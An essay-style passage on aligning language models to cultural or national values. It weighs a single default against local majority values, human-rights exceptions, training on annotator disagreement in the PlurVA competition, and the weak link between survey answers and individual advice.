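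Defenders of local alignment reply that a single default isn't neutral either. When GPT-4o answered much as Finns do, it was no more neutral for a Jordanian user than a model with Jordanian values would be for a Finn. A single default also serves minorities poorly, including religious conservatives in Finland. This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks leaving a model alone avoids choosing whose values it reflects, but it doesn't show that the model should reflect those of the national majority instead.

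One compromise is to follow local views except where they conflict with human rights. It works well for questions such as how formally to address a boss. It is harder to apply to homosexuality, which is a matter of opinion in a survey but a matter of safety and freedom for a gay user in Cairo. Zhou and colleagues think that training a model on written human-rights principles would only partly resolve the tension.

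Another option is to keep people's disagreements in the training data instead of using only the majority answer. In the Indonesian part of the PlurVA competition, five people judged each question. A model trained on all five votes predicted the majority answer with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for a model trained on the majority answer alone.

Reproducing a population's spread of opinion is still an odd way to advise one person. If 55% of a country favours housing one's parents, a model that recommended it to a random 55% of users would match the survey perfectly, but its advice would ignore each user's situation. Survey answers are also a poor guide to particular decisions. Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A woman who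 asks whether her father should move in might be better served by a model that explained what families like hers usually consider and asked what mattered to her. That would not improve the model's score on a test of closeness to the national average.
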